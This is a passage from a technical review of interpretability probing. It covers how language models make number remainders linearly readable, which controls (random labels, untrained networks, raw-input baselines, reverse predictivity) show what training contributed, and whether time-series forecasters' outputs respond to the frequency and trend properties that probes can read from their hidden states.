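The clearest evidence comes from the resampled version, in which Fu and colleagues replaced each number with a random draw that preserved every number's overall frequency but removed any connection to the surrounding words and other numbers. The spikes remained, but the remainders became unreadable. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce spikes, while separable remainders require information about the contexts in which numbers appear.

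Swapping tests how much the surrounding words contribute. Each document keeps its words but receives a run of consecutive numbers from other documents, so the numbers still follow each other in a natural order. Kappa falls from 85.4 to 28.8. When the model instead sees each number with its own text but without any other numbers, kappa is 45.0. Words thus seem more informative about last digits than neighbouring numbers are, and the model learns most from having both.

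The experiments do not completely separate the effect of interactions between numbers from the effect of context length. Fu and colleagues split each sequence into segments to limit how many numbers were visible together, which also gave the model less text to learn from. Some of the loss they attribute to missing interactions may therefore come from shorter context. Conversely, a shorter context usually contains fewer numbers.

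With two tokens of context, the model sees only the token immediately before the one it predicts, but it still scored higher than two classical ways of making word embeddings from the same text, word2vec (kappa 29.3) and a method based on co-occurrence counts (kappa 27.1). Every altered version except the resampled one scored well above chance, so no single source of information is necessary.

### Architecture and optimizer

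Recurrence alone does not prevent a network from making remainders readable. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, both recurrent networks with a linear memory, did well on the original text. A four-layer LSTM failed, as the original twelve-layer LSTM had, so excessive depth is unlikely to explain the failures.

Remainders became linearly separable when Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which gives the training signal a more direct path back to the embeddings. This suggests that the original LSTM had trouble getting information about context into its embeddings. The original LSTM also had only 101 million weights outside the embeddings, compared with 185 to 189 million in the other networks, but this is a less likely explanation because remainders became separable once residual connections were added.

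The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, had a smaller effect:

| Network | Kappa at T = 10 with Muon | Kappa at T = 10 with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

AdamW is a standard optimizer and Muon is a newer one. In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embeddings, at the same learning rate as in the other runs, so the differences in the embeddings must come from how the rest of the network trained. Each score is an average over 30 probe fits, which makes the measurement more precise but does not show how much the score would change if the network were trained again. The 3.4-point gap for Mamba-2 could be due to chance.

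### Learning remainders from addition

A model trained only on addition can also acquire readable remainders, if the numbers are long enough to need several tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of three digits. With both optimizers, the embeddings developed sharp spikes, and kappa was nearly perfect for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10.

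The need to carry explains this. To add 137,905 and 200,418, the model has to output the tokens 338 and 323. The last two tokens of the inputs add up to 1,323, but the output token can only be 323, with 1 carried over. In general, each output token is

c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000,

where *a_i* and *b_i* are the corresponding input tokens and γ_i is the carry, 0 or 1. The model therefore has to learn addition modulo 1,000. The remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 are all determined by the remainder modulo 1,000. The networks also use the same matrix for input embeddings and for scoring output tokens, so this pressure acts on the embeddings directly.

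Nothing wraps around if every number, including the sum, fits into one token. Models trained on such sums up to 999 developed spectra that varied with the optimizer and the random seed, and kappa stayed near chance. One of them still learned to add new pairs correctly, after a sudden jump in test accuracy. A model can therefore add single-token numbers without making these remainders linearly readable in its embeddings.

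This result also suggests a different explanation for the missing spikes in the model that Zhou and colleagues trained only on addition. They attributed the spikes in GPT-2-XL to pretraining on text. But their addition problems used single-token numbers with sums of at most 520, so the model never had to learn addition with wrap-around. Periodic embeddings can come from either pretraining or learning addition across several tokens.

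To test tokenization more directly, Fu and colleagues changed only the tokenizer. On six-digit addition, the model learned the spikes and the remainders with three-digit tokens, but learned neither when most numbers had their own token. Each token also appears much less often in the second case, so the missing wrap-around may not be the only cause of the failure.

The base of the number system determines which remainders become readable. Probes recovered remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 perfectly after training on base-15 addition. In base 16, the spectrum had peaks at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem, which allows a model to split addition modulo 10 into independent problems modulo 2 and 5. Sixteen is a power of a single prime, so addition modulo 16 cannot be split this way. However, the parity of a sum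 still depends only on the parity of the two numbers in base 16, so parity would still be useful to learn. The theorem may therefore explain why bases 10 and 15 are easier, but not why parity was unreadable in base 16.

### Larger models and longer numbers

Fu and colleagues also probed eight publicly available language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million weights to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion. Kappa was at least 98 for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in all eight models. GPT-2 is smaller than the 300-million-weight transformer in the main comparison, so size alone does not explain the lower scores there.

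Remainders modulo 3, 7 and 9 are harder because a number's last digit says nothing about them. These are the kappas for five of the models:

| Model | T = 3 | T = 7 | T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

The negative scores probably result from how the embeddings represent digits. If numbers that differ by 1 in a single digit, such as 137 and 147, have similar embeddings, a probe will tend to give them the same label. But numbers that differ by 1, 10 or 100 never have the same remainder modulo 3, 7 or 9, so this tendency makes the probe worse than guessing.

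For numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, Fu and colleagues probed the hidden state of the last token in a middle layer. In the seven models they tested, kappa was at least 97 for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and between 88 and 99 for the remainder modulo 1,000. When a six-digit number is split into two groups of three digits, as in Llama-3, the last token alone determines all of these remainders, although Fu and colleagues consider this a harder test because that token does not determine the whole number. The remainder modulo 7 depends on both tokens, and probes for it stayed at chance.

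### Nonlinear probes and the LSTM

Fu and colleagues repeated their comparisons with two nonlinear probes: a small neural network with 64 hidden units and a recursive feature machine, a kernel method that learns which directions in its input matter. A high score from either probe would show that the LSTM's embeddings arrange remainders in some regular but curved way. It would not change the finding that remainders are not linearly accessible in those embeddings, because that finding concerns only linear probes.

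A low nonlinear score would not prove that the LSTM's embeddings lack such an arrangement. In the worked example with *B* = 2 and 1,000 numbers, odd and even numbers alternate 999 times along a line. A network with 64 hidden ReLU units can switch between two answers at most 65 times along it, so it would also score near chance, even though the embedding is the number itself.

The LSTM's chance-level scores also apply only to its embeddings, so remainders might still be readable from its later layers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that linear probes for sines and cosines recover periodic features of a sum from a Llama model's hidden states, starting around layer 15.

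## When does a good probe score show that training put the property there?

A good probe score is evidence about training only if the same probe does clearly worse on an untrained copy of the network. Even then, the property may be just as easy to predict from the raw input, or the probe may be reading something correlated with it. Each alternative explanation has its own control:

| Other explanation for a high score | Control |
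|---|---|
| The input already reveals the property | Predict the property from the raw input, without the network |
| Any large network would make it readable | Run the same probe on a copy with random weights |
| The probe learned the task itself | Train the probe on random labels |
| The probe reads a correlated property | Repeat the test on data where the correlated property does not vary |

The right raw-input baseline depends on the claim. A linear probe on the raw input cannot recover the frequency of waves with random phase, so a probe on any network that makes frequency linearly readable will beat it. A nonlinear model on the raw input is much harder to beat, because it can compute the frequency of a clean wave almost exactly. Hidden states cannot add information about the input, so a probe that beats the nonlinear model suggests that the network has made the property easier to learn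 from a limited number of labelled examples.

Sharma and colleagues ran a nonlinear baseline of this kind for a more demanding readout. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the power spectrum of a random process from DVA-PFN's hidden states, then trained the same decoder together with a new encoder on the raw data. The two setups did about as well as each other, but two of the three training runs on the raw data collapsed to a constant output, while the decoder on the hidden states trained stably.

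### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's hidden states. For their control task, they gave each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. If "bank" becomes an adverb, it is an adverb in every sentence. These labels follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by memorising the labels of words from its training data. The selectivity of a probe is

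selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

Popular probes on the language model ELMo were not selective. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second, but much less selective, so considering selectivity can change which layer looks best.

Later work questioned whether this control isolates the probe's ability to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random task may be trivial and unlike natural language, because the best strategy for it is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the hidden states came from an untrained network, so the random task measures more than what the probe can memorise.

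For periodicity, testing with random labels also doesn't reveal the most likely problem, which is that a nonlinear probe computes frequency itself, using a rule that works on new waves. Such a probe would look selective because it would fail on random labels, which follow no rule. To detect this, researchers have to run the same probe on the raw input or on an untrained network.

Some studies shuffle the labels of individual examples instead. No probe can predict the random label of an example outside its training data, so this control only shows what score to expect by chance.

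### Untrained networks

A random-weight control uses the same architecture, inputs and pooling as the original experiment, but the network's weights are those it had before training. Sharma and colleagues ran this control on DVA-PFN and on nanoTabPFN, the network that learned only from decision trees:

| Network | Property | Probe | R², trained | R², untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVA-PFN | frequency | linear | 0.998 | 0.18 |
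| DVA-PFN | frequency | nonlinear | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| DVA-PFN | mixing weight of two waves | linear | 0.997 | 0.64 |
| nanoTabPFN | frequency | linear | 0.951 | 0.089 |

The nonlinear probe provides no evidence about what training added, because it scores equally well on an untrained network. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the probe's capacity to learn the mapping itself.

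The linear scores do show an effect of training, since only the weights differ between the two columns. Training contributed different amounts to properties with nearly identical final scores, adding 0.82 to the R² for frequency in DVA-PFN but only 0.36 to the R² for the mixing weight.

The nanoTabPFN result is an average over five models, each compared with its own initial weights. Sharma and colleagues also tracked the linear probe's score while training 15 models of three designs, and the score rose steadily in every model.

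Sharma and colleagues did not report this control for the four publicly released networks. The error of their spectrum decoder rose from 0.006 to 0.519 on an untrained DVA-PFN. But they did not retrain the decoder on the untrained network's hidden states, so this does not show how much a new decoder could recover from them.

A probe on an untrained network can reach most of the score it reaches on a trained one. In *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) gave language models six classification datasets, with each series both written out as digits and plotted as an image. Linear probes on the hidden states of three pretrained models had average F1 scores of 0.611, 0.649 and 0.672. The same probe on a model with random weights scored 0.583, while simple guessing strategies scored below 0.30.

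The result depended on the input format. With digits alone, the random model scored 0.572, higher than the pretrained Llama model's 0.547. With images alone, the random model scored no better than always guessing the most common class, while the pretrained models scored between 0.596 and 0.678. A random-weight control run on one input format may therefore not apply to another.

A single set of random weights may also be unusually good or bad. *Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) therefore compares each of seven released models with five untrained copies, using identical preprocessing and pooling.

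### Why random networks can score well

The hidden states of an untrained network are random functions of its input. A weighted sum of enough random functions can approximate almost any smooth function, and Kutluozen and colleagues use this fact to argue that a high linear score becomes uninformative as networks get wider. They prove that a linear readout with a mean squared error of at most ε exists, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of random features *d* satisfies

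d ≥ k K² R² / (ε δ).

Here *k* is the number of properties, *K* is a bound on the size of each feature, and *R* measures how complicated the properties are for this kind of feature. For one property with *K* = *R* = 1, 2,000 features are enough for an error of 0.01 with a 5% probability of failure. If *R* is 10, the formula gives 200,000. Fewer may be enough, since about 100 random features were enough in Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation.

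The untrained DVA-PFN has 128 activations per hidden state, yet the linear R² for frequency was only 0.18. This may differ from the simulation's result because frequency is a more complex target. It depends on products of values from different times, while the simulation's targets were the two numbers that generated the input. A much wider untrained network might make frequency linearly readable too, which would be a reason to give a random-weight control exactly the same width as the trained network.

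The probe's settings also affect the comparison with an untrained model. Kutluozen and colleagues tested DINOv3, a pretrained image model, on drawings of people and animals whose positions they knew. With a fixed ridge penalty, the mean R² for position was 0.88 for the pretrained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained copy reached 0.66. The fixed penalty had lowered the untrained copy's score more because its features varied less.

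Sharma and colleagues also used a fixed penalty. They rescaled each activation to the same variance, which removes differences in scale between individual activations, but combinations of activations can still vary very little. Some of the gap between 0.18 and 0.998 could therefore come from the penalty. Cross-validating the penalty for both networks would test this.

### How much of the hidden state does the property explain?

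A linear probe can succeed even if the property accounts for a tiny part of what varies in the hidden state. The backward regression that Kutluozen and colleagues run, from the property *z* to the hidden state *h*, measures that part. They call its score reverse predictivity:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − Wz − c‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖².

*W* and *c* are the weights and constants of the best linear prediction. Suppose a hidden state has 100 activations with equal variance. One equals *z*, and the other 99 are unrelated to *z*. A linear probe recovers *z* with an R² of 1, but *z* explains only 1% of the variance in the hidden state, so R²_rev is 0.01.

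Kutluozen and colleagues compared three versions of the network in their simulation, each with 1,024 units:

| Network | R², property from hidden state | R², hidden state from property |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Trained without the penalty | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 |

Training raised reverse predictivity in both cases, but how much depended on the penalty. On the drawings, reverse predictivity separated DINOv3 from its untrained copy more clearly than the ordinary probe did, with 0.18 against 0.02.

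Higher reverse predictivity is not a reliable sign of training, though. On two standard sets of synthetic images, pretrained models had higher probe scores than untrained ones but lower reverse predictivity. The untrained models' hidden states varied in only a few directions on these images, so a few properties could explain much of the variance.

Reverse predictivity for a single property cannot exceed the share of variance along the first principal component, the direction in which the hidden states vary most. Sharma and colleagues report that this share is 73.6% in TabPFN 2.5 and that the component has a correlation of 0.882 with frequency. If both numbers describe the same waves, frequency linearly explains at least 0.736 × 0.882² ≈ 57% of the variance in the pooled hidden states. That figure is high partly because the waves differ only in frequency and phase. There is also no untrained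 TabPFN for comparison.

A property encoded faithfully along a curve also scores low, so the raw angle φ is a poor predictor for circular features. Replacing it with cos φ and sin φ solves only part of the problem. If a hidden state holds the first five harmonics of the phase with equal strength, cos φ and sin φ explain only a fifth of its variance, even though a linear probe recovers both perfectly.

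Remainders of whole numbers can be tested with one indicator variable for each residue class. The best prediction of an embedding is then the mean of its class, so

R²_rev = Tr(S_B) / (Tr(S_B) + Tr(S_W)),

where S_B and S_W are the between-class and within-class scatter. This equals the share of Fourier power at the harmonics of *T*, leaving out frequency zero. Reverse predictivity therefore inherits the weakness of Fourier spikes, because it ignores the direction of the scatter. If the class means have a variance of 1 and the within-class variances along two directions are 100 and 0.01, R²_rev is about 0.01 whether or not a probe can separate the classes.

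### Baselines for a real forecaster

Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026), in *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, combined several of these controls on real data. They studied Toto, a model that forecasts measurements used to monitor computer systems, such as request latency and disk usage. The data came from BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 time series of such measurements. They made five random splits, each with 500 series for training, 421 for validation and 422 for testing.

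Toto received 1,024 observations at a time, in 16 patches. Linear probes then predicted four labels from its hidden states:

- Cadence is the sampling interval, in two groups called short and medium.
- Metric type is gauge, rate or distribution.
- Domain is application usage, infrastructure or database.
- Cardinality is the number of variables recorded together, in four ranges.

Cadence comes from the metadata and describes how often the system takes a measurement, not the frequency of a cycle in the signal. A daily cycle takes 1,440 steps with measurements every minute and 288 with measurements every five minutes. Signals with the same cadence can also have many different periods or no cycle at all.

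For the raw-input baseline, Mavani and colleagues trained three neural networks on the same windows of observations, and a set of decision trees on 15 summary features, including spectral ones. They also ran the probe on Toto with random weights and on Toto with its trained blocks in a random order. These are the average macro-F1 scores on the test series:

| Label | Toto | Best raw-input model | Random weights | Trained blocks in random order | Shuffled labels |
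|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.567 | 0.486 |
| Metric type | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.321 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.362 | 0.394 | 0.317 |
| Cardinality | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.250 | 0.428 | 0.217 |

The evidence that training contributed is clearest for cadence. Toto beat every baseline in all five data splits, and random weights scored only slightly above chance. The probe on reordered blocks also did poorly, so the trained weights help only when the blocks run in roughly the right order.

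The raw-input models had to learn from 500 series, while Toto had already learned from a large collection of similar data, so Toto's advantage over them does not mean that its hidden states contain more information about cadence. Some of the advantage could also come from familiarity with the BOOM series, since Mavani and colleagues do not know whether that collection included any of them.

The probe predicted domain better from Toto than from either altered version, so training made domain easier to read from Toto. But decision trees predicted it equally well from the raw input.

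Cardinality, the number of variables, shows how a baseline can receive information that the probe lacks. The neural networks received each variable in its own channel, with empty channels filled with zeros, plus a channel giving the share in use, so they could count the variables. The probe on Toto used an average over variables, which removes the count. Even without these channels, the decision trees scored 0.663. Toto's low score may reflect the averaging, much as pooling over patches can remove phase.

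### Correlated labels

Metric type and domain are related in BOOM, with an association of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a probe for one could partly be reading the other. Mavani and colleagues therefore repeated each test within a fixed stratum, a group of series that share the same values of the other two labels:

| Label | Series in the test | Toto | Random weights | Six summary statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
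| Cadence | infrastructure gauges | 0.697 | 0.586 | 0.485 |
| Metric type | application usage, short cadence | 0.502 | 0.395 | 0.371 |
| Domain | gauges, short cadence | 0.406 | 0.350 | 0.376 |

Cadence and metric type kept their advantage in all five divisions, while domain beat the summary statistics in only three. The strata were small, with 11 to 26 test series per class. Mavani and colleagues didn't retrain the raw-input models within them, so these tests omit the strongest baseline.

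The six statistics, which include the mean and the largest absolute value, describe only the last patch and do not depend on the order of its values, so they are a weak baseline for a property related to time. Over the whole dataset, a probe on them scored 0.409 for cadence, below the 0.486 for shuffled labels.

Fixed strata also control only for properties the researchers have labels for. Cadence had almost no association with metric type or domain, but systems with different sampling intervals may differ in other ways. Mavani and colleagues suggest that Toto may pick up temporal regularities that correlate with cadence, and they leave testing this explanation to controlled experiments.

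They repeated the audit on MOMENT-base with fewer baselines. The cadence probe scored 0.632 with trained weights and 0.556 with random weights. The trained weights scored higher in all five divisions, but training contributed much less than in Toto.

### Moving the readout without moving the forecast

Even a probe that beat every baseline would not show that a forecaster uses the property. Mavani and colleagues tested whether a forecaster uses burstiness. They defined burstiness as the largest deviation from the typical level in the patch the model has to forecast, relative to the normal variation of the series. They chose this property because a change in burstiness implies a definite change in the forecast.

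The test starts with a calm series and mixes its hidden states in Toto's last block with those of a donor series:

h_new = (1 − β) h_calm + β h_donor.

One donor came from the burstiest quarter of the test data, and a second was random. A linear probe for burstiness has weights *w*, so its readouts after the two exchanges differ by

β w · (h_bursty − h_random).

The sign of this difference is the same for every positive β. The bursty donor raised the readout more than the random donor for 65.5% of the calm series, but the forecasts did not follow:

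| β | Share of forecasts that were burstier with the bursty donor |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 39% |

The forecast therefore did not follow the probe readout, but this is weak evidence that Toto's forecasts don't use burstiness. The probe had an R² of only 0.106 on new series, about the same as the 0.111 from the six summary statistics, so the hidden states contained little linear information about burstiness. The forecast measure also used the median of 16 sampled forecasts, which smooths out spikes whose timing the model cannot predict, even if the individual samples contain more of them. The random donors could also differ from the bursty ones in ways other than burstiness.

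The MOMENT version of the test matched the two groups of donors on number of variables, recent statistics and labels. The readout again moved in the intended direction for most of the series (59%), but the bursty donor gave the lower forecast error in only 37% to 41% of cases.

Mavani and colleagues also tested whether a fitted probe keeps working on data from other sources. They probed for coordination, which is how much the variables of a series shift in the same direction at once. They applied the BOOM probe without refitting to 11 forecasting datasets, where its average R² was −0.94, and to four widely used long series, where it was −17.7. These scores show that a direction found on one dataset may not have the same meaning on another, which is also a risk for a frequency probe fitted only to synthetic waves. A newly fitted probe might still find coordination in the new data, so the scores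 do not show that Toto fails to represent it there.

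## Do forecasts change correctly when the period changes?

When the frequency of a noisy wave changes, most forecasting models change their forecasts in the right direction but by too little. Yang and colleagues measured these changes in the same nine models whose hidden states they probed, so their results show whether a model's forecasts follow the frequency when it is accessible in the hidden states.

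### Matched histories

The test uses pairs of series that share the same noise and differ in one parameter. For frequency, it has five steps:

1. Generate a noisy sine wave with, for example, four cycles in 256 steps, and continue it for another 16 steps. The first part is the history and the rest is the true future.
2. Generate a second series with five cycles in 256 steps, using the same amplitude, starting phase, baseline and noise values.
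3. Subtract the first true future from the second. The noise cancels, so this difference is purely the effect of the extra cycle. It serves as the reference change.
4. Give the two histories to the model separately, and subtract the first forecast from the second.
5. Compare the difference between the forecasts with the reference change.

Subtracting one forecast from the other also removes any error they share. *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (2026) relies on the same cancellation in paired tests of systems driven by a known external input.

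In a seasonal autoregression, the future also contains random shocks that no forecaster could predict, so Yang and colleagues set these to zero when they compute the reference change. Moirai and Sundial produce random forecasts, so for these two models Yang and colleagues average 64 samples per history and use the same random seed for both histories.

### Aligned gain

To compare the two changes, Yang and colleagues first subtract from each its own average over the 16 steps. Let q_h be the centred change in the forecast at step *h*, and r_h the centred reference change. The aligned gain is

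g = Σ q_h r_h / Σ r_h².

A gain of 1 means that the part of the forecast change that follows the reference has the right size. Suppose the forecast covers only four steps and the reference change is 0, 2, 4, 6. After centring, it is −3, −1, 1, 3, and the sum of squares is 20. These are the gains for five possible forecast changes, with the error expressed as a fraction of the length of the centred reference change:

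| Change in the forecast | Gain | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, −1, −2, −3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2, 0, 2, 8 | 1 | 0.89 |

The last row has a perfect gain even though the forecast change dips and then jumps, while the reference rises steadily. Its centred values are the reference plus 2, −2, −2, 2, a pattern that is uncorrelated with the reference and therefore does not affect the gain. The relative error *e* includes this pattern:

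e² = (g − 1)² + e_⊥²,

where e_⊥ is the relative size of the part that does not follow the reference.

Errors of this kind are common. Yang and colleagues tested seven single-parameter laws on nine models, for 63 combinations. The median relative error was 1.06, slightly worse than if the forecast had not changed. Only 8% of combinations had a gain between 0.8 and 1.2, a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and a relative error of at most 0.5. The models were better at changing the forecast's average level. Without centring, the median gain rose from 0.42 to 0.84 and the median error fell to 0.54.

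Even an ideal forecaster may have a gain below 1, because it cannot determine the frequency exactly from a noisy history. Yang and colleagues therefore score each model by dividing its gain by that of a reference forecaster, which is given the equation and the nuisance quantities. These scores can exceed 1. With 256 steps of history, the reference has a gain of 0.87 for plain sine waves and 0.85 for seasonal dependence, so a score of 0.64 for a sine wave corresponds to a gain of about 0.56.

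### Scores for periodic properties

These are the scores for three of the seven laws, together with a control experiment on a single, much cleaner tone:

| Model | Frequency, noisy sine wave | Frequency, clean single tone | Seasonal dependence | Trend slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.46 | 1.01 | 0.57 | 1.01 |
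| Toto | 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Sundial | 0.22 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Time-MoE | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.54 | −0.45 |
| TTM-R2 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.69 |
| Timer-XL | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.82 |
| Moirai | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.12 |

No model comes close to the reference on noisy sine waves or seasonal dependence. The seasonal test keeps the period fixed and changes only the strength of the dependence, by 2% or 5% of its range. A low score on this test therefore means the forecast does not repeat the past more strongly when it should.

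Yang and colleagues changed the frequency of noisy sine waves by one, two or four cycles per window in either direction. The average score hardly depended on the size of the change, at 0.27 for one cycle and 0.30 for four, but the effect of size differed between models. Chronos-2 and both versions of TimesFM responded more strongly to larger changes, while TTM-R2's score fell from 0.29 for one cycle to 0.06 for two.

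The clean tone gives the most direct evidence that a frequency can be accessible without affecting the forecast correctly. The probe's correlation is 0.999 times the reference's in both Chronos-2 and Timer-XL, but the response score is 1.02 for Chronos-2 and 0.27 for Timer-XL. When Yang and colleagues added a second tone, Toto's response score fell by 0.21, although accessibility fell by only 0.025.

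### Frequency or phase?

Six models' near-perfect scores on the clean tone may mostly reflect how well they follow its phase. In the two-tone experiment that this control matches, the lower frequency changes by only 0.12 or 0.3 cycles per window. If the starting phase is the same, an increase of 0.3 cycles per window shifts the wave by 0.3 × 360° = 108° at the end of the history. Over the next 16 steps, the same increase adds less than 7° to that shift.

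A model that picked up the new phase but continued the wave at the old frequency would still have a gain of about 0.95, pooled over all starting phases, for a noise-free wave with four cycles per window. A gain near 1 on the clean tone is therefore weak evidence that the forecast uses the new frequency.

The noisy test avoids this problem because adding a whole number of cycles leaves the phase at the end of the history unchanged, so a model that kept the old frequency would have a gain of 0. But the test is also harder, because the noise is much stronger and one extra cycle shifts the wave by only 22.5° after 16 steps. The two tests differ in noise, frequency range and the role of phase, and Yang and colleagues did not vary these separately.

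Noise cannot be the only obstacle, because response scores are also low for the drive frequency of the heat source in the forced-diffusion series. The accessibility of this frequency is 0.98 to 1.00, but TTM-R2, Timer-XL and Moirai score between −0.04 and 0.05, and the other six models score between 0.32 and 0.56. The scores of those six are low even though their individual forecasts closely match the shape of the reference forecaster's, with an R² of 0.92 to 0.96.

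The extra harmonics in these series may contribute to the weak responses. The third harmonic is weaker than the first but oscillates three times as fast, so it contributes 30% to 93% as much to the wave's steepness. A model that smooths it out would miss part of the reference change. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did check how much the score depends on the information given to the reference forecaster. When the forecaster is not given the nuisance quantities, its gain for drive frequency falls from 1.00 to 0.92, which would raise the best model's score only to about 0.61.

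Scores are higher for the linear state space series, whose cycles are irregular. The same six models score between 0.70 and 0.83 for its frequency, and the other three score between 0.07 and 0.26. So irregular cycles are no harder to follow than regular ones, at least when the window contains 12 to 32 cycles.

### Trend slope as a contrast

Trend slope is almost perfectly accessible in eight of the nine models, but the forecasts of three of these eight, Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL, change in the wrong direction. When a rising series becomes steeper, these three models' forecasts tend to tilt further down.

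This is consistent with how these models forecast single series. Yang and colleagues regressed the tilt of each forecast on the slope of its history and found negative coefficients for all three models, so the models tend to forecast a fall after a rise. Confusion between trends and other kinds of series does not seem to be the cause, because linear classifiers on the models' hidden states correctly identify 87% to 96% of trends. Forecasting a reversal might be reasonable on real data, where many trends end. The reference forecaster uses the fact that the trend will continue, which the model is not given.

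TimesFM 2.5 has two output layers that produce forecasts from the same hidden states. The layer trained to predict the median has a gain of 0.92 for trend slope, while the layer trained to predict the mean has a gain of 0.65. No probe on the shared hidden states could predict this difference, because it arises in the output layers.

TimesFM 3 has the opposite mismatch, with a low probe score but an accurate response. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the model's separate detrending step causes this mismatch. When they disabled the step, the probe ratio for slope rose from 0.37 to at least 0.998.

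### What probe scores predict

Probe scores help identify which models respond better to periodic properties. Across the nine models, the rank correlation between accessibility and response is 0.92 for noisy sine waves and 0.82 for seasonal dependence. These are the two properties whose accessibility varies most between models.

The probe scores still do not predict the size of the response. TimesFM 2.5 has an accessibility ratio of 0.77 for frequency and a response score of 0.46, while Timer-XL has 0.62 and 0.05. For seasonal dependence, TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 both have a ratio of 0.93, but their response scores are 0.52 and 0.71.

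Nine models are also a small sample. If they were a random sample of forecasters, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.82 would run from 0.34 to 0.96. Larger models and better training could improve both scores without one causing the other.

Generally poor forecasting does not explain the weak responses either. Yang and colleagues used separate data to select the 49 of 63 combinations in which the model forecast better than a simple baseline. The median gain in this group was 0.64, compared with 0.42 across all 63. However, five of the 49 had negative gains, and the group's median relative error was 0.92.

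### Editing the hidden state

Yang and colleagues explain the gap between accessibility and response by comparing two changes to the hidden state: the one that would produce the right forecast, and the one that actually occurs when the history changes. To find the first, they compute the Jacobian *J*, a matrix that describes how a small change in each activation affects each of the 16 forecast values. They then look for the edit *v* that minimises

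‖Jv − r‖² + λ‖v‖²,

where *r* is the uncentred reference change and the penalty keeps the edit small. Finally, they add a fraction of this edit to the hidden state, run the rest of the network, and divide the resulting forecast change by the fraction.

The edits work in all 63 combinations, with a median gain of 1.00 and a median relative error of 0.06, so the hidden state can produce the right change. But the test is not demanding, because Yang and colleagues compute the edit from the correct answer, and in Chronos-2 it can adjust 13,824 activations to match 16 numbers. For periodic properties, the experiment also moved the forecast by only a small fraction of the required amount, with medians across models and layers of 0.19 for noisy sine waves and 0.11 for seasonal dependence.

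When the history changes instead, the hidden state typically moves almost at right angles to the required edit, with a median cosine similarity of 0.028 (about 88°). According to the Jacobian, 99.6% of the squared length of this movement lies in directions that leave the forecast unchanged.

Testing whether forecasts respond to a change in frequency can separate accessibility from use. Suppose a hidden state has two activations, the forecast depends only on the first, and a change in frequency affects only the second. A linear probe on the second activation would recover the frequency perfectly, but the forecast would not respond to it.

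The low cosine is not enough to show that this happens in the forecasters. If the movement were exactly the required edit plus a component 36 times as long that had no effect on the forecast, the cosine would be 0.028, but the forecast would still change correctly. The figure of 99.6% is not surprising either. Because the forecast has only 16 values, a random direction in any of these models would have about 99% or more of its squared length in directions that do not affect the forecast.

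Multiplying the hidden state's actual movement by the Jacobian gives better evidence, because this leaves out movement that doesn't affect the forecast. The median gain predicted this way is 0.28, so the movement contains too little of the required change. But this result largely restates the weak response in terms of hidden states, and it doesn't explain why training produced a network in which changing the frequency moves the state in the wrong direction.

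### The shuffled-target control

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the edits required for different inputs share a structure. They collected the edits for one parameter and found the smallest set of shared directions that retained 90% of the gain. The median was 16 directions, or 0.26% of the available dimensions. One could read this as evidence that the model has a compact mechanism for a parameter such as frequency.

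The control gives each input the reference change of another input from the same law, so the target no longer matches the history. The median number of directions needed is again 16, and the number is the same for correct and shuffled targets in 51 of the 63 combinations. The correct targets do better on both measures of compactness in only six combinations. A compact set of effective edits is therefore not evidence of a mechanism that links the parameter in the history to the right forecast.

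The shuffled targets come from other inputs of the same kind, so they still have the shapes typical of the law. The correct targets need fewer directions and retain more gain than random targets of the same size in 40 of 63 combinations. The edits thus reflect the shapes of forecast change that a law requires, but rarely depend on matching each change to the history that requires it.

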